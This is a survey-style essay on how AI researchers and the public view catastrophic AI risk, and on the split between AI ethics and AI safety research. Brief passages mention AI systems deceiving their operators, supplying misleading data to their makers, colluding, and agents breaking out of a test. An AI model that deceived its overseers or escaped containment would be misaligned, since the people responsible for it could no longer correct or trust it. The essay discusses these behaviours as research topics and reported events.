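Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but safety researchers differed from both. They rejected the off switch almost completely. They were also much more likely to think that existing methods can produce general AI, so part of the disagreement is about technology rather than danger.

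Even outside the safety group, researchers who called the risks overstated did not necessarily dismiss them. Across all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these figures total 120 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think the danger is real but some people exaggerate it.

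Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried on average. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the overall relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

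Even this may be weak evidence about ordinary AI researchers. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and they are worried. The averages in the table suggest that only seven or eight of them answered. But if they scored two points above everyone else on the familiarity scale, they alone would produce a correlation close to −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the rest. Field could check this by leaving them out and recalculating the correlation.

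### Arguments and messengers

In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers. Gates took each one through the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked what they thought. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to find the most common objections, and based the statements in his survey on those objections.

According to Field's summary, Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer material written for, and usually by, people like themselves. They liked technical arguments more than philosophical ones. An engineer who hears about the paperclip machine, for example, wants to know which training method would produce it and whether anyone has seen the problem on a small scale.

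In his own survey, Field had each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. The texts were Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article about AI misuse that did not mention superhuman machines. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, which fits what Gates had heard. One reader objected that a forecast extrapolated from a graph, saying that anyone who could do that reliably would be rich from the stock market.

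None of the texts clearly changed respondents' minds. Average concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and they read for a few minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that one good article will convince a sceptical profession.

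### Researchers compared with the public

The public seems more worried than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A typical researcher who puts the chance at 10 percent would probably have said "not very likely". The comparison is inexact, though, because "somewhat likely" may mean 60 percent to one person and 15 percent to another.

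Researchers and the public may differ less about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Only 34 percent of researchers wanted slower progress in December 2024, but the public was polled later, after a summer of escaped agents and resignations. The more recent Cybernews poll suggests that researchers may have moved in the same direction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

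Members of the public expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, expected this by 2028, and the public by 2037. Yet in a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts and only 17 percent of American adults thought AI would be good for the country over the next twenty years. So overestimating how fast AI is improving doesn't seem to be why people outside the field fear it.

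Age has no consistent effect. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the Associated Press poll, 70 percent of Americans under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 or over. A Russian poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026 found the opposite pattern. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 49 percent of Russians under 30 thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, compared with 68 percent of those over 60. The different questions may explain some of this, because a young American who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking about finding a job, while the Russian poll asked specifically about control.

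Views also differed by party in the United States, though majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought AI was moving too fast.

### Four explanations of who is concerned

Field favors the explanation that knowledge produces concern. For example, a researcher might assume that people can always switch a machine off, then become worried after learning about instrumental convergence. AI Impacts found more concern among people who had thought more about the issue, which fits this explanation. But Hinton and LeCun are both experts and still disagree, so knowledge can't be sufficient.

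The same correlations would appear if concern produced knowledge. Someone who is already anxious about AI is more likely to read the forums where people discuss it, and to learn terms there that few people come across by accident, such as "coherent extrapolated volition". Sceptics have little reason to study AI safety. Their ignorance could still leave them wrong, but it would be a result of their scepticism rather than its cause.

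Peers may also influence researchers' concern about AI risk, but the surveys have barely measured this. In 2023, 55 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to think she has misunderstood her own subject. If most researchers in a department were worried but kept quiet, each would think the others were sceptics. Gates's finding that researchers prefer to hear from other machine learning researchers is consistent with peer influence, but machine learning researchers may simply be better at answering technical objections.

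The fourth explanation is that having a career stake in AI discourages researchers from worrying about its risks. In Field's survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were so few industry respondents that the difference could be chance. They were also less likely than academics to say that safety work wastes time, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Safety researchers have a career stake too, since their jobs exist because of the danger. People choose jobs partly based on their opinions, so a match between job and opinion does not show which came first.

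A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it measures knowledge, concern, friends and jobs all at once. An experiment could do better. A university could recruit 800 doctoral students in machine learning, paying them so that those indifferent to AI safety would also take part, and randomly assign them to four groups of 200. The first group would take a term-long course on AI safety. The second would take an unrelated course and be told how other researchers answered the AI Impacts survey. The third would get both the safety course and the survey results, and the fourth would get neither. The university would measure every student's knowledge and concern at the start, at the end and a year later.

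If knowledge produces concern, students who took the safety course, even those who would never have chosen it, should become more worried than students who didn't. If peers influence concern, seeing the survey results should change opinions even among students who learned nothing about instrumental convergence. To find out whether concern also produces knowledge, the university could offer everyone the same optional reading afterwards and see whether the students who were more worried at the start read more of it.

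Researchers can't assign people to careers at random, but they could follow students into their first jobs and compare those an AI company hired with equally worried applicants it narrowly rejected. If those hired became less worried over the next two years and the others did not, the job would be a likely cause.

In a study at Harvard, the audience of a public event gave estimates before and after it. Because the same people answered both times, the study can show whether their opinions changed during the evening, which a single survey can't. It can't show the reason for any change. People might have responded to an argument, a speaker's reputation or the mood in the room, or some might have guessed what answer the organisers hoped for. Answers given right after the event also don't show whether any change lasted.

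The audience was also very unlike the researchers in the larger surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Even leaders of organisations concerned with AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent in February 2026. Part of the difference may come from the Harvard question, which was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and from the two years of progress in between. But the main reason is probably a selection effect, since the audience chose to come. The organisers could have learned more by giving out seats by lottery and asking the same questions of those who missed out.

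## The division between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Researchers who study AI's dangers also disagree with one another. Many AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, while many AI safety researchers think their critics neglect the harms that could be largest.

In 2011, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach described a different gap in a reply to critics who thought *Moral Machines* had neglected the futurists' work on friendly AI. The reply, reprinted in the forum post *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI*, said that "two separate groups" were working on the safety of robots: the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians" around the Singularity Institute. Allen and Wallach attributed the split to different expectations about how capable machines would become over the next few decades. They granted that a way to keep a machine's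 goals stable would help machine ethicists too, but wondered whether anyone would find one. They hoped the two groups would work together more.

Neither man expected superhuman machines soon. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) called himself sceptical about the Singularity and thought even a machine able to follow moral principles was a remote prospect.

Luke Muehlhauser, one of the futurists, thought both groups had lost by ignoring each other, and he tried to close the gap. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for a machine ethics that would still work during an intelligence explosion. They recommended starting from theories that define what is good by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

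Readers of the forum post argued about whether such theorising was premature. One suggested first building a machine less intelligent than people to see what it was like. Another replied that the lessons might not apply to a more intelligent machine, and that a machine more intelligent than its makers realised might give them misleading data.

### Whether the later division continues the old one

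Today's AI safety community descends fairly directly from the singularitarians. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei, turned their fears into five technical problems, such as how to supervise a system that does more than its supervisors can check.

AI ethics and AI safety mostly had different origins. Ethics researchers drew on critical theory and the social study of technology, and they began by studying software that was already making decisions about people. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, cites Virginia Eubanks, who wrote of a "digital poorhouse" well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women and for fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned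 men.

Machine ethicists and AI ethics researchers mostly work on different problems, despite the similar names. A machine ethicist wants a hospital's program to decide well whether to press a reluctant patient to accept treatment. An AI ethics researcher is more likely to ask why the hospital is automating that decision and which patients the program misjudges. The Andersons' program learned from ethicists' judgements, which is closer to how AI safety researchers now try to give machines human values.

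In 2011 the disagreement was largely about how soon machines would become very capable. It has since come to include questions that better forecasts would not settle, such as whom to trust with the technology and whose safety to protect. An AI ethics researcher who came to expect superhuman machines by 2030 might still distrust the companies proposing to control them. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang thinks Harris was asking whose safety the summit was about.

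### How often the two sides write papers together

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring these communities together, published Roytburg and Miller's network study in its 2026 conference proceedings. The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025.

1. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "power-seeking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept papers that matched at least one.
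2. The keywords let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model reject those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442.
3. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. There were 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both.
4. They gave each author a score based on his or her papers, and linked authors who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564.

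Of the co-authorship links, 83.1 percent joined authors on the same side. Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply that the authors were split about 55 to 45 between the two sides. If co-authors were paired at random, both would come from the larger side in 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 percent, of pairs, and both from the smaller side in 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25 percent. Chance alone would therefore put about 51 percent of links within a side.

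The observed share is much higher, but it doesn't show why. Researchers may prefer colleagues who share their views, which is homophily in the strict sense. They may also write papers with the people they meet in departments and at conferences that specialise in one subject, so a fairness researcher may never have met a safety researcher.

Part of the excess comes from the method. If Ana and Ben write two papers on facial recognition together, the method uses those papers both to label them as ethics researchers and to link them. Co-authors would therefore tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in match, so the comparison can't correct for it. A fairer test would label Ana using only the papers she wrote without Ben.

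The paper also describes the 83.1 percent as links between people who work exclusively on one side. This can't be right, because someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers cannot have written one together, so there would be no links across the divide. The calculation must include authors with a mixed record, presumably counted on whichever side they were nearer to. Such authors make up 51 percent of the 4,564, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

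### The few authors who connect the two sides

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of these chains, and the top 5 percent were on 88 percent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and would be fragile without it.

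When the labels were shuffled, the same authors were still on 53 and 86 percent of the chains. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever the subject, so most of the concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also calculated how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors could connect.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five links | Connected within seven links |
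|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of the pairs made up of one ethics and one safety researcher would have been connected within five links, so the two groups are somewhat separate. But an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from a safety researcher than from another ethics researcher. AI ethics may be several small communities rather than one, with lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists who seldom write together.

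The study covers only conference papers. It misses journals, where many philosophers and lawyers publish, and the forums and company reports where much safety work first appears.

### Which problems they share

In a March 2026 literature map, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two communities study. They collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and listed 60 risks typical of ethics research and 56 typical of safety research. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks. When a paper from one field matched a risk on the other field's list, they took this as a sign of overlap.

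They found seven areas of overlap:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- systems whose makers specified or understood their requirements badly
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Other problems belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers studied automated decisions that people have no way to appeal and software that manages workers. Safety researchers studied outsiders who tamper with a machine's rewards, and machines that improve themselves or collude with one another.

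The fields look much closer together on this map than in the network study. Both can be accurate, because people can work on the same problem without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The two studies also define the fields differently. Roytburg and Miller include "explainability" on their safety list, so they would count a paper on explaining loan decisions at least partly as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count the same paper as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference.

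Work grouped under the same heading can still address different problems. If a bank's program refuses a customer a loan, she needs an explanation that tells her what she could change. A safety researcher wants to look inside a model to see whether it is deceiving its operators. The same technique might help with both, but an explanation simple enough for the customer could be useless to the researcher.

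Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' abstracts were in meaning. The similarity rose over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. The two researchers warn that the use of AI to write papers may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### The dispute over distraction

Critics of extinction talk argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that the people AI harms today are often those whom society already treats badly. They object that putting extinction first would make these people wait for help while governments deal with a danger that may never arrive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar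 complaint on behalf of poorer countries, where misinformation was doing damage before chatbots existed. Gebru and Torres go further and accuse companies of using talk of safety to avoid answering for present harm.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also argues that job losses and concentrated power were plain to see, while after sixty years of predictions nobody had seen a machine improve itself repeatedly or scheme against its makers, so people should lower their estimate of that danger. The absence of such machines was weak evidence even in 2025, because for most of those sixty years no machine was capable enough to do either. Later events have weakened the argument further. By September 2026 Amodei was reporting that companies used AI to build the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test.

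The opposing argument starts from the size of the possible loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that people can care about both kinds of risk. Its main point, summed up in the title, is that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. In 2023 the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to AI today.

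That calculation doesn't settle how to spend additional money. If $10 million of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, and the same money might do more good if spent on fixing a hospital's faulty diagnostic software. If it lowered the chance by one in a million, it would save 8,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the 5 percent is itself a guess that changes with the wording of the question.

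Roytburg and Miller report another complaint, that ethics researchers ask for things like justice and inclusivity, which engineers can't easily build into a model. This is a fair criticism of advice to programmers, but a weaker one of advice to legislators, who can forbid the police to use facial recognition without knowing how to improve the technology.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, whichever field it comes from, and to include researchers on both social and catastrophic harms in political discussions of AI safety. That would at least help people see that whether extinction is a real danger and whether talk of it distracts from other harms are separate questions, which the dispute has mixed together even though the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

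### Tests of whether one concern crowds out the other

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. Both steps need evidence, since ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, and investment does not necessarily make people forget about bias. Executives who call for self-regulation while resisting laws could well be distracting governments, but companies also publicly express concern about immediate harms, which damage their brands.

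Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated various outcomes of AI.

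The extinction headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result, from the second experiment, did suggest a distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, small enough to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so for this kind of rating the distraction is either absent or very small.

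A blogger on the safety side concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't support such a broad conclusion. People can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a minister with limited time for AI has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Seeing five headlines in one day is also different from following the news for years.

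The evidence about institutions is mixed. At the 2023 summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, covered civil rights and labour as well as biological weapons. Foundations also continued to fund work on present harms after the burst of attention to extinction in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group so far. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work mainly on such harms.

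None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in all AI topics was rising after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they otherwise would have. A better test would follow a fixed budget, such as a research council's annual funding for AI and society, and see which applications the council rejected once it began funding those about catastrophe.

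Campaigners who fear extinction may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. But someone alarmed by a message about jobs might support retraining programmes and take no interest in controlling superhuman machines.

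### Proposals for cooperation

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to end the dispute before most of the public had heard of it. Baum (2016) argued that some actions would reduce both short-term and long-term dangers, so nobody had to choose between them. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". It proposed instead a division between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Under that division, presentists and futurists would mostly be allies.

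Baum wrote that societalists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support research on designs that are safer now and later, and back policies that address both present and future AI. For instance, requiring hospitals to report every serious failure of a medical robot would protect patients now and give regulators practice before the machines become more capable.

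His scheme works best where the two sides want the same thing. It helps less when they must share a fixed budget, or when a measure serves one aim at the expense of the other. For example, publishing a model's inner workings lets outsiders check it for bias, but might also help a terrorist remove its safeguards.

Others tried to remove the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted a clearer account of research priorities than the terms "near-term" and "long-term" allow. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* calls it a mistake to think the two sets of issues are unconnected. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, suggested that both sides had reason to care about the neglected period in between. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing kinds of AI could make other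 catastrophes more likely. For example, software that spreads rumours could leave a country less able to respond to a pandemic. Researchers in both fields would have reason to study that.

Roytburg and Miller made more practical suggestions. Researchers could build tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Conferences could use reviewers from both fields. Ethics researchers could borrow safety researchers' tools for looking inside models, and safety researchers could borrow methods for asking the public which values a machine should follow.

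Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that different groups can work with it while understanding it differently. Biden's order united such groups on paper until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Agreement tends to break down when someone has to define the terms precisely enough to write a rule. Wang points out that a model could satisfy California's 2024 safety bill, which concentrated on mass casualties and huge financial losses, and still discriminate in ways that the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called unsafe.

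There is little evidence that any of these proposals changed how researchers work. The two fields' abstracts have become more similar, which could be an effect of the proposals but has other possible explanations. Roytburg and Miller give a single figure for collaboration across all six years, so their study can't be used to tell whether collaboration has increased since Baum wrote. The clearest result is the creation of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where researchers from both sides can present their work at the same conference, though its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
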